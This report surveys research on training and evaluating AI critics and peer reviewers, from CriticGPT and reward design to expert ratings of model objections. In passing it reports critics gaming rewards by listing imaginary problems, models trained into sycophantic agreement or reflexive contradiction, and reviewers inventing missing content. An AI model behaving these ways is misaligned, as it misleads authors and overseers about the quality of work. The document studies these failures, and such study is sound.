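OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is an early critic that learned from planted errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to review code written by ChatGPT:

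1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into the code and describes it as if they had found it in a review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compares three critiques by models with their own description of the bug. They rate whether each one catches the bug, whether it omits anything serious, whether it contains nitpicks or invented bugs, and how helpful it is overall.
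3. OpenAI uses the overall ratings to train the critic with RLHF, much as it trained ChatGPT.

The planted bug gives the contractor something definite to look for in a critique. Contractors agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on that code did much worse.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes per piece of code. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques 63% of the time. It is unclear whether the alternative was human critiques, as the paper's abstract says, or ChatGPT's critiques, as OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* says.

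McAleese and colleagues also added a search procedure. Software repeatedly makes the model quote another passage of the code and comment on it, which produces 28 candidate critiques of different lengths. It then picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}$$

A higher $\lambda$ favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented bugs. A developer can use $\lambda$ to adjust this balance without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues write that they don't know which balance is best.

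The training also seems to have made the model better at telling real bugs from false ones. Even without the search, CriticGPT detected more naturally occurring bugs, with higher precision, than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

Most of the code that CriticGPT trained on contained a planted bug, so it had little training in accepting sound work. The closest test of this used ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless," most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT objected to one of these answers, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of cases, the reviewer agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. So CriticGPT seems to have found real problems that people had missed, but about three-quarters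 of its objections were wrong, minor or unconvincing.

OpenAI has since trained another code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to check code that people no longer have time to read. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), the reviewer's developers favored precision over detection so that false alarms wouldn't erode programmers' trust.

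### What the penalty for false objections does

A simple reward shows how training can set this balance. Suppose a critic earns one point for each true objection and loses $c$ points for each false one:

$$R = \text{true objections} - c \times \text{false objections}$$

If the critic thinks a claim has a chance $q$ of being wrong, it can expect to earn $q - c(1-q)$ by objecting and nothing by staying silent. It therefore does best to object whenever

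$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Take 1,000 claims, 50 of which contain an error. Suppose the critic can sort them into four groups:

- 20 look very suspicious, and 18 of these are wrong.
- 60 look somewhat suspicious, and 18 are wrong.
- 220 look slightly suspicious, and 11 are wrong.
- 700 look fine, and 3 are wrong.

The table shows what the critic would learn to do with different penalties, if it knows how common errors are in each group.

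| Penalty $c$ | Objects if the chance of an error is above | True objections | False objections | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 950 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 36 | 44 | 25 |
| 1 | 50% | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| 20 | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the critic learns to object to everything. Doing so already earns the maximum of 50 points, so training doesn't reward it for examining the claims more closely.

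If the penalty is too large, the critic learns not to object. Better checking would still increase its reward in principle, but reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and a critic that has stopped objecting is unlikely to produce the correct objections that would be rewarded.

A moderate penalty gives the critic a reason to improve its judgment. If the penalty were 0.25 and the critic learned to check the 60 somewhat suspicious claims and clear the 42 that are sound, its reward would rise from 25 to 35.5 points.

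Someone has to decide which objections are true. If only planted errors count, the critic loses points for objecting to the author's real mistakes and learns to overlook them. The reward must also count each error only once, or the critic can get a higher reward by splitting one objection into five.

### When the reward makes a critic too cautious or too aggressive

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran into both problems in *Critique-RL*. Their critic comments on another model's answer to a grade-school math question, and that model then revises its answer. At first, they rewarded the critic based only on the revised answer.

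One reward was 1 if the revised answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The critic trained with it became too cautious. It turned fewer right answers wrong but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. Another reward was 1 for fixing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one. The critic trained with that reward became too aggressive, fixing more wrong answers but still turning too many right ones wrong.

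A similar calculation can explain this. Suppose an objection makes every right answer wrong and fixes half of the wrong ones, and let $q$ be the chance that the original answer is wrong. Under the first reward, the critic earns $0.5q$ on average by objecting and $1-q$ by approving, so it should object only if $q$ is above about 67%. Under the second, approving earns only $0.2(1-q)$ on average, so it should object whenever $q$ is above about 29%. The real critic's objections had less extreme effects, but the second reward still encourages it to object more often.

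Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. To fix this, Xi and colleagues trained the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a point whenever it correctly judges the original answer as right or wrong. The second stage keeps that reward and adds the reward for the revised answer. For one 7-billion-parameter model, they report gains of about 9% on the kinds of task used in training and 6% on other kinds.

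*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found a similar pattern in training a critic of website code. Training in stages worked better than rewarding only correct judgments, rewarding only useful feedback, or mixing both rewards from the start.

A critic can also reach the right verdict for an invented reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to list the problems in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward depended on how close the score was to an expert's. The model could therefore score a flawed proof correctly, list imaginary problems, and still earn the full reward.

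To prevent this, they trained a second model to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the score, then multiplied the reward by its rating. The average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs were as accurate as before, so testing only the scores would not have shown the improvement. But the second model also produced these ratings, so the critic may partly have learned what that model rates highly.

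### Rewarding the features of a good review

Checking whether a criticism of a scientific paper is true is harder than checking a math answer, so developers of AI paper reviewers have often rewarded features that good reviews tend to have.

In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) rewarded a small model for the share of its sentences that criticize, suggest a solution, give an example, offer praise or serve one of several other purposes. The reward also included a measure of how much the review's wording overlaps with the paper's. It did not depend on whether a criticism is true, so in a review of the supplement study, a false objection to the correct percentage could earn as much as the true objection that the comparison group is missing.

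REMOR's reviews scored more than twice as high on this reward as human reviews. Because the model was trained on the same reward, this shows that the training worked as designed, but not that the reviews were better.

Taechoyotin and Acuna also tried weighting the parts of the reward based on people's choices between pairs of reviews. Of a total weight of 9, overlap with the paper's wording received 8.67 and criticism received 0.01. They thought the version with equal weights gave more substantive feedback. Using people's preferences to set the reward can therefore remove nearly all the incentive to criticize.

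In *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model to imitate reviews, then used reinforcement learning to reward ratings close to the human average and reviews that a judge model preferred to a reference review. When they rewarded only the ratings, the reviews became generic. When they skipped the imitation stage, the model rated most papers around 6, a fairly safe guess because many papers in the data scored between 5 and 6. Imitation may therefore be useful preparation for reinforcement learning, even if it teaches little about finding errors.

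Reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation between ReviewRL's ratings and human ratings from 0.34 to 0.63 on 472 papers. Unlike OpenReviewer's average rating, this is evidence that the model can tell stronger papers from weaker ones. A judge model also rated the correctness of the claims in ReviewRL's reviews at 4.52 out of 5, up from 4.18. But Zeng and colleagues didn't test ReviewRL on planted errors or count its false objections to sound passages.

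For IntelliAsk, Sharma and colleagues had four experts rate questions from human reviewers and models on three points: whether answering takes real thought, whether specific content in the paper supports the question, and whether the question is about that paper in particular. They trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train IntelliAsk and to produce the automatic scores above.

Reinforcement learning raised the total score of the larger model's questions from 0.28 to 0.55 out of 3. The score for requiring thought rose from 0.05 to 0.23, and the score for being about the paper rose from 0.09 to 0.20, but the score for evidence fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.12. Authors would therefore have had to work harder to answer questions that were no better supported.

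Human experts gave IntelliAsk's questions 0.66 out of 3, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (0.60) but less than those of OpenAI's o3 (0.80), which had no such training. Human reviewers' questions scored 1.57. Like those of REMOR and ReviewRL, IntelliAsk's main evaluation doesn't measure how often the model challenges sound work.

### Training for friction itself

A critic can also be trained to make people reconsider, without having to be right about an error. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025) presents such training for groups working on a shared task. The paper uses "friction" more narrowly than this report does, to mean the slowdown when people stop to examine each other's assumptions. A "frictive state" arises when group members hold conflicting beliefs about something relevant to the task. For example, one person might believe that two blocks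 weigh the same while another has seen evidence that they don't. The model responds with a remark that prompts the group to reconsider but doesn't have to take a side, such as "Has anyone compared those two on the scale?"

In theory, the training is a contest between two models, or policies. One, $\pi_\phi$, describes the conflict in words ($\phi$), and the other, $\pi_f$, writes a remark in response ($f$). Their objective is

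$$\min_{\pi_\phi}\max_{\pi_f}\ \mathbb{E}\big[P(f \succ \phi \mid x) - \beta D(\pi_f) + \beta D(\pi_\phi)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, and $P$ is the chance that an expert would prefer making the remark to leaving the conflict as it is. $D$ measures how far each model has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective discourages this. The model that writes remarks is trained to maximize the objective and the model that describes conflicts is trained to minimize it, so the writer has to learn to handle conflicts that are hard to address.

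In practice, Nath and colleagues train a single model on pairs of remarks, one better than the other, by minimizing the average of

$$\big(1 - \beta(\Delta R + \Delta R')\big)^2$$

$\Delta R$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better remark when the model is given both the conversation and a description of the conflict. $\Delta R'$ measures the same shift when the model is given only the conversation. The expression is zero when the two shifts add up to $1/\beta$, so the model is trained towards a preference of a fixed strength.

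Real conversations contain few suitable training examples. In recordings of 500 groups solving a logic puzzle, people made only about 3.5 probing remarks per group. Nath and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o identify conflicts, write remarks and score them. This produced about 69,000 pairs of remarks for the puzzle and 57,000 for simulated conversations about weighing blocks. They report that people who compared the remarks in 100 pairs agreed with GPT-4o's judgments.

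GPT-4o then compared the trained model's remarks with those of a model that had only imitated good remarks. On the puzzle, it preferred the trained model's 75.7% of the time. A model trained with DPO, a standard way to train on preferences, won 70.8% of the same kind of comparison. On transcripts of real groups weighing blocks, which neither model had trained on, the trained model won 90.9% and the DPO model 89.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Since GPT-4o also wrote and scored the training data, these results mostly show how well the model learned GPT-4o's preferences. Nath and colleagues leave tests with live groups to future work.

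The model also can't learn from these pairs when to stay silent. The objective compares making a remark with leaving the conflict alone, but the training pairs only compare one remark with another, so in effect there is no penalty for an unnecessary remark. A reviewer trained this way might ask equally thought-provoking questions about sound and faulty claims. Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could halt a collaboration, and suggest safeguards such as a minimum number of turns between remarks. They describe deciding when to intervene as an open problem.

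### Training against sycophancy

Training a model to agree less can teach it to contradict people instead of judging what they say, particularly when the training examples are one-sided. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training a model on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer is always right and the model confirms it. The model learns to confirm users' answers even when they are wrong, because agreeing works as well as checking in every training example. If the user were always wrong, the model would probably learn to contradict, since that would work as well as checking.

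*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a reward that can favor either agreement or judgment. A model has to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem is correct:

| | User's answer is wrong | User's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Model says it is wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Model says it is right | $s$ | 1 or $s$, whichever is larger |

The number $s$ represents how readily an evaluator rewards agreement. If $s$ is at least 1, agreeing never earns less than disagreeing, so the model has no reason to do the addition. If $s$ is 0.5, the model should disagree only when the user has more than a two-thirds chance of being wrong. If $s$ is 0, every correct verdict earns 1 and every mistake earns nothing, so the model can do well only by judging correctly, provided users are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

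*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests for overcorrection using 1,000 cases in which a model answered a question incorrectly and the user then suggested the right answer but expressed uncertainty. A model with good judgment should usually accept the correction, but the study found that training models only to be skeptical of users can make them reject true information.

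The study's own method, SMART, uses reinforcement learning to improve how a model reasons about a question. Models trained with it accepted between 65% and 80% of correct suggestions and also resisted incorrect ones well. Llama 2 accepted slightly more correct suggestions when it reasoned step by step without this training (75.2%) than it did with SMART (72.1%), but step-by-step reasoning alone was poor at resisting incorrect ones. The results suggest that training can reduce sycophancy without producing a model that contradicts everything, although even the best of these models rejected about one correct suggestion in five.

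A lower sycophancy score alone doesn't show that a model's judgment has improved. Yao and colleagues point out that how often a model changes its answer depends on how strongly a user's claim influences it and how firmly it initially held the answer. In their experiments, later training changed the firmness much more than the influence. Training that only made a model less likely to change its answers would lower its score, but the model would also keep its wrong answers. As a reviewer, it might keep repeating a mistaken objection after the author had answered it.

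Shapira and colleagues propose a more cautious approach. They train on human approval as usual but add a constraint that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level before that training. Among the models that satisfy this constraint, they choose the one closest to what the usual training would produce. This seems less likely to teach a model to contradict people, because it only prevents an increase in agreement. But it leaves the earlier sycophancy in place, and Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their models was there before preference training. For models like theirs, developers who want a less deferential reviewer would also have to change the earlier stages of training.

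## How good the objections are, as judged by experts

Planted-error tests can't easily show how many of a reviewer's ordinary objections are right. Measuring that takes people who know the field, and they have to read the paper and check each objection. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, organized a large effort of this kind. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 objections to 82 papers. (This is a different group from the one that ran the ICML trial.)

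### Rating objections one at a time

All 82 papers had appeared in *Nature* or a related journal, 73 of them in *Nature Communications*. The journals had released the referees' reports, and the authors had posted the manuscript that the referees read, so human and AI reviewers commented on the same version. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each wrote one review per paper. They could open supplementary files, run code and search the web, except the publisher's sites. Each model could raise at most five objections per paper and had to support them with quotations.

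A scientist from the paper's subfield then rated every objection, human or AI, in three steps:

1. Is the objection correct and clearly stated? If the scientist has even a slight doubt, it counts as incorrect and the rating stops.
2. Does it matter? A significant objection would help improve the paper. A marginally significant one, such as a typo, is still worth keeping. An insignificant one would be better left out, and the rating stops.
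3. Does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

Kim and colleagues call an objection "fully positive" if it gets the top mark at every step. The share of fully positive objections is a stricter measure of precision than the share of correct ones. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct objections (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
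|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's objections were wrong nearly twice as often as the best human's (13.8% against 7.7%). But its correct objections were more likely to matter and were better supported, so a significantly larger share of its objections were rated positively for correctness, importance and support. The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human on that combined measure.

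The limit of five objections probably helped the models here, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for AI. A reviewer limited to five objections leaves out typos, while a human referee lists them, and each one lowers the share of objections rated fully positive. The top-rated humans' reviews were more than twice as long as GPT-5.2's and received 544 fully positive ratings in total, compared with 259, so an author would have gotten about twice as many useful objections from the best human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human's only 48.6% of the time.

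However, the scientists picked the top-rated human reviewer after rating all the objections, which favored the humans because that reviewer's figures include some luck.

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same objections. The two agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time, but because most objections were rated correct, two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time. The published figures imply that when one scientist called an objection wrong, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic better suited to such lopsided ratings, which puts agreement at 0.82 out of 1. Still, the share of wrong objections is less certain than it appears in the table. The scientists agreed on the three levels of significance just 59.9% of the time.

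The comparison between reviewers is more reliable than the exact percentages if the scientists were equally unsure about human and AI objections. But they could probably tell them apart, because the AI reviews had a distinctive format and the final survey asked about the AI reviewers by name.

### Field norms, excessive demands and things that weren't missing

Of the scientists' written comments, 260 described a weakness of the AI reviewers. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that a reviewer didn't know what was normal in the field. Another 46 were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 were about reviewers calling something missing when the paper contained it.

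One example of the first complaint concerns a particle-physics paper from an experiment at CERN, the European laboratory. The physicists measured how often a particle decays in a certain way by fitting a curve to their data. They took some of the numbers that determine the curve's shape from simulations and kept them fixed during the fit, so the result depends partly on numbers that the paper doesn't list. GPT-5.2 objected that nobody outside the experiment could therefore reproduce the measurement, and requested the missing values and a compact description of the statistical model.

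The scientist who rated the objection agreed that the paper leaves out this information but called the comment irrelevant to this paper. CERN keeps the information internally, and authors there aren't expected to release it except in special cases.

The objection's factual claim is true, and so is the inference that an outsider couldn't redo the fit, but GPT-5.2 misjudged how much this should count against the paper. Under the three-step rating, such an objection could pass the first step and fail the second, which would lower the share of objections rated fully positive without lowering the share rated correct.

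Researchers writing a single paper can't change how a large collaboration handles its files, so GPT-5.2's objection is of little use to them. It could still be reasonable to raise with CERN, since a field's habits can be bad and an outsider may notice what insiders have stopped questioning.

An objection that something is missing is easier to judge. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting climate models' known underestimation of fine-particle pollution there. The objection was a false alarm, because the scientist pointed to seven lines and an equation in the study that make this correction.

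Kim and colleagues say such errors occur because, when the text is too long for a model to take in at once, the software summarizes the earlier parts and loses details. This can't be the only cause of wrong objections, because Gemini's were wrong slightly more often than Claude's, even though Gemini could take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at a time and Claude about 200,000. Making the reviewer search the paper before it calls anything missing, as EquiReview-R does, seems a more direct remedy than enabling it to take in more text.

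The same scientists wrote 132 comments about the AI reviewers' strengths. They most often praised them for checking statistics and methods (45 comments), then for reading submitted code (28). In a paper on simulating electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in the text with the authors' program and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions of the method the authors had used. No other reviewer of that paper had checked this. The scientist judging this comment was impressed, and admitted to not usually reading code because it takes too long.

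### How much the AI reviewers repeat each other

Kim and colleagues also compared different reviewers' objections to the same paper. They counted two objections as similar if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4, which had matched human labels on 92.7% of a small test set, classified the 65,704 pairs. About 21% of the pairs from two different AI reviewers were similar, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two humans.

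Part of this difference arises because the AI reviews were shorter, averaging 4.2 objections to the human reviews' 8.8. If two reviewers share exactly one objection and each raises four, one of the 16 possible pairs matches, or 6%. If each raises nine, one of 81 pairs matches, or about 1%. A rough adjustment for length cuts the gap from sixfold to threefold, which is still large given that the models were made by three different companies.

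The overlap with humans was much lower. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's objections, about the same as another human did (25.8%). For 83.0% of a human's objections, at least one of three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper, but they made the same complaint for only 46.3%. An editor who replaced three human referees with three models would therefore lose about half of the humans' objections.

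About a quarter of the AI objections were ones that no human had raised. The scientists rated 81.8% of these new objections correct, close to the 84.4% for the AI objections that humans had also made. The new objections were a little less likely to be highly significant. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore contributes something, but a second and third add less.

### Precision, recall and the length of the list

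Few people can get 469 hours of expert time for each new model, so Kim and colleagues built an automatic test, PeerReview Bench. An AI judge applies the three-step rating to reviews of 78 papers. Precision is the share of a reviewer's objections that the judge rates fully positive. Recall is the share of the human referees' fully positive objections that the AI reviewer also raises. Recall differs from the detection rate in a planted-error test because an AI reviewer gets no credit for a real flaw that every human referee missed.

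With a limit of five objections, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% and a recall of 26.6%, while Gemini 3.0 Pro had a precision of 53.4% and a recall of 37.7%. This difference could arise just because GPT-5.4 has a higher threshold for objecting. But thresholds alone can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, did worse than GPT-5.4 on both measures.

Kim and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare their own free service, the CMU Paper Reviewer, with two others:

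| Reviewer | Limit on objections | Average number raised | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer with GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| CMU Paper Reviewer with GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| CMU Paper Reviewer with Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | None | 11.1 | 59.8% | 45.4% |

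Raising the limit from 5 to 15 objections doubled the number GPT-5.4 made and greatly improved recall, with no loss of precision, so the lower limit had excluded good objections. GPT-5.4 also stopped well short of 15 on average, which suggests that its own threshold kept out more weak objections than the limit did.

The two reviewers that use Claude Opus 4.7 show the opposite. OpenAIReview raised four times as many objections as the CMU service, but its recall was only two points higher and its precision was 14 points lower. Roughly eight of its objections per paper fell short of the standard, compared with one or two from the CMU service. The limit may not fully explain these results, because the services also differ in other ways.

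These precision figures are probably too high, because the AI judge rates objections more favorably than the scientists did. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's objections fully positive, while the judge rated 88.9% fully positive. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures are 53.1% and 75.5%, and for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 50.2% and 53.4%. The judge scored a new set of reviews, but Kim and colleagues had changed little about how the models produced them, so better reviews are unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's 29-point gap.

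The judge also seems to favor some models more than others. Its ratings put GPT-5.2 about 36 points ahead of Gemini 3.0 Pro, while the scientists' ratings put the gap at 10. Kim and colleagues say one of the judge's failings is leniency towards technically detailed objections, which may benefit models that write them. Authors who use the CMU service shouldn't expect 95% of its objections to be worth acting on.

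The service tries to correct the weaknesses the scientists described. It attaches a proposed edit to each objection, accounts for limitations already stated in the paper, and lets authors dispute an objection, which the model then defends or withdraws.

### When a reviewer is harsh about a published paper

Kim and colleagues assessed the models' objections but set aside their overall verdicts, which Hamroun (2026) examined in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*. Four current models each reviewed 200 articles that *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and 17 other journals had published that year, and 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. The total implies that the other two did so for 92.5% on average.

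Hamroun then planted one flaw in the methods or statistics of each article. The models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws. This range is somewhat lower than the 30% to 71% in Litvak's test on psychology papers, but the two tests used different errors.

In Hamroun's view, the models had low sensitivity and also low specificity, meaning they passed too few sound articles. This treats a harsh verdict on a published article as a false alarm. There is a case for this, since referees had already examined these articles, the authors had presumably revised them in response, and editors had accepted them. An editor who followed the models would have delayed most of the articles the journals wanted to print.

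But an article can deserve publication and still have real weaknesses for a reviewer to find. Human verdicts are also an unreliable standard. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same submissions independently. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Competent human reviewers who didn't know that Hamroun's 200 articles had been published might well have rejected some of them.

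"Major revision" is also a common first response. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (2026), human reviewers of 300 manuscripts for eye-research journals recommended rejection 73.3% of the time and major revision 22.7% of the time. Hamroun's measure counts both as harsh, which makes these reviewers harsh in 96% of cases. The manuscripts were ordinary submissions, many of them probably weak, so the figure isn't a direct comparison. It does show that a reviewer who asks for major revision isn't necessarily being unusually severe.

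The harsh verdicts are therefore weak evidence about false alarms, but the differences between the models are more informative. If one model recommends major revision for all 200 articles and another recommends it for only a minority, they can't both be right. A model that recommends major revision or rejection every time also doesn't help an editor tell the articles apart, even if its verdicts are right.

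Counting false alarms requires checking the objections behind the verdicts. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* did this only for defects with a clear answer. It left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and lack of novelty because people can reasonably disagree about them. Referees often ask for major revision for these same reasons, so an AI reviewer could do well on a count that excludes them and still make unreasonable demands.

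### Choosing between whole reviews

The most favorable result for AI comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which compared whole human and AI reviews of 124 papers. The papers came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The human reviews were unusually good. In a survey, 88% of the 74 authors who replied rated theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a special prompt and web search.

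GPT-5.5 then judged each pair of reviews without labels showing which one an AI had written. AI judges can favor whichever text comes first, so a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it in both orders. The AI reviews scored better than the human reviews on every measure that King and Worthington could construct. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases, according to *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026).

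Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to both the AI judge and the editors. Li cites a criticism that AI models think alike, which would make GPT-5.5 a poor judge of a review by Claude. Li also doubts that the editors could assess a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its authors or referees had.

King and Worthington had anticipated part of the first objection. They used a judge from a different company and rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews still outscored the human ones. In a later check, they also gave GPT-5.5 the manuscript, and Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that it still chose the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

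These checks deal with style and with ignorance of the paper, but different models may also tend to criticize the same things. The overlap Kim and colleagues found between models from different companies makes this a serious possibility. If GPT-5.5 would have raised many of Claude's objections, it will tend to rate them above the different objections the human raised. A result as one-sided as 132 out of 134 would be expected if the AI reviews were far better, but also if the judge consistently preferred certain kinds of objections.

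The editors' choices are harder to explain this way. Even allowing for chance in a sample of 30, they preferred the AI reviews clearly more than half the time. But Li's second objection still applies. The complaint about China's air pollution would seem strong to anyone who hadn't found the seven lines that answered it.

Authors are well placed to judge reviews of their papers because they know the work better than any editor. In *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) gave authors in the life sciences an AI review of a paper of theirs that human referees had already reviewed. The AI tool, qed, breaks a paper into its claims and looks for gaps in the support for each. The 109 authors who gave ratings scored both kinds of review from 0 to 5 on seven qualities. The human reviews scored higher on five, including insight, use of evidence and finding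 the most relevant gaps. The two were about equal on clarity and politeness.

This comparison put the AI at a disadvantage because authors judged one AI review against the combined comments of typically three referees, and they knew which was which. There were conflicts of interest on both sides, since Mastboim and Rechavi founded qed and Lemberger manages the service that supplied the human reviews. Li concedes that authors may also be biased toward the review that requires less of them. Still, authors do sometimes prefer AI reviews, and those at AAAI-26 favored them in more categories than they favored the human ones.

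### Whether work is right and whether it matters

Another way to avoid disputed judges is to see what happens to the papers. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu had GPT-4o score finance papers presented at major conferences in 2024, then checked which had appeared in the field's three leading journals within two years. The model's training data ended before the conferences, so it couldn't have included the outcomes.

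A paper that scored one standard deviation higher overall was 44% more likely to appear in one of those journals, even after allowing for the authors' reputations. This is an increase of 2.9 percentage points over a base rate of 6.5%. Only the model's scores for correctness and clear writing helped predict publication in those journals, not its scores for originality and significance.

Instructing the model to consider importance didn't help. Lu, Luo and Yu gave it a well-known guide for referees, which says that most submitted papers are correct and that decisions often depend on importance. The scores for originality and significance remained uninformative, and the overall score stopped predicting publication. The same split between correctness and importance appeared with 41 accounting papers and with GPT-5.

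This only appears to contradict Kim and colleagues' study, in which scientists found the models' objections more significant than the humans'. Those scientists rated whether an objection would help improve a paper, whereas Lu, Luo and Yu tested whether a model could tell an important paper from a minor one. A reviewer can find a serious gap in an argument without knowing whether the argument is important.

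Only about 18 of the 276 papers in the main finance analysis (6.5%) reached a leading journal, so the analysis could have missed a weak link between the significance scores and publication. Conference organizers had also already selected the papers, no doubt partly for their importance, which leaves less variation for a model to detect. And a correctness score that predicts publication doesn't show that the objections in the accompanying report are right, because the model might give careful papers higher scores without correctly identifying the errors in careless ones.

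### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Who or what supplied the verdict | What they judged | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Scientists in the subfield | Single objections | Wrong more often than the best human's, but more often fully positive |
| King and Worthington | GPT-5.5 and three former editors | Whole reviews, in pairs | Better than paid experts' |
| Lemberger and colleagues | The papers' authors | Whole reviews, on seven qualities | Worse on five, about equal on two |
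| Hamroun | Journals' decisions and planted flaws | Recommendations and flaws found | Harsh, inconsistent and often blind to flaws |
| Lu, Luo and Yu | Later publication | Scores for papers | Informative about correctness, not about importance |

The studies disagree most about accuracy. King and Worthington found that the AI reviews contained fewer incorrect claims than the human ones, while Kim and colleagues found that AI objections were wrong more often than those of each paper's best human referee. This is partly because the studies compared AI with different groups of reviewers. King and Worthington included every review the service had, regardless of quality. When Kim and colleagues compared the AI with each paper's worst referee instead, all three models had a higher share of correct objections.

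The studies also counted different things. King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscript, which can catch false claims that something is missing but not demands for things nobody in the field provides. Specialists who mark an objection incorrect at the slightest doubt will also reject more. Claude Opus 4.8 may also make fewer mistakes than Claude Opus 4.5, the older model that the scientists rated. Specialists would have to rate Opus 4.8's objections one by one to settle this.

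The type of judge also seems to matter for whole reviews. Editors who don't know whether a person or an AI wrote a review have tended to like the AI reviews. In *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two such editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. This pattern isn't well established, however. King and Worthington also cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

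Verdicts depend most on the model. In the study of eye-research journals, ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejection for only 2% of the manuscripts, while Hamroun's harshest model never gave an article a better verdict than major revision. *All accept no reject evaluating LLMs as peer reviewers* (2026) compares six OpenAI models on 137 manuscripts. GPT-4o and three others approved more than 98% of them. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, approved about 67%, as the human reviewers had, but agreed very poorly with those reviewers on which manuscripts to approve.

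## What false alarms and nitpicks cost

A language model can write an objection in seconds, but the author may need hours to find out that it is wrong. Whether a skeptical reviewer is worth using depends on how many false alarms it raises for each real error it finds, and on how much a false alarm and a real error each matter to the author.

### A brief with 100 citations

Suppose a lawyer uses GPT-5.4 to check a brief with 100 citations, 5 of which point to the wrong page, and the model performs as it did on court opinions in Verma's test. With the original prompt, it would find an average of 2.4 of the 5 errors (48.5%) and wrongly flag 14.8 of the 95 correct citations (15.6%). The stricter prompt would raise those averages to 3.3 errors found and 21.5 false alarms.

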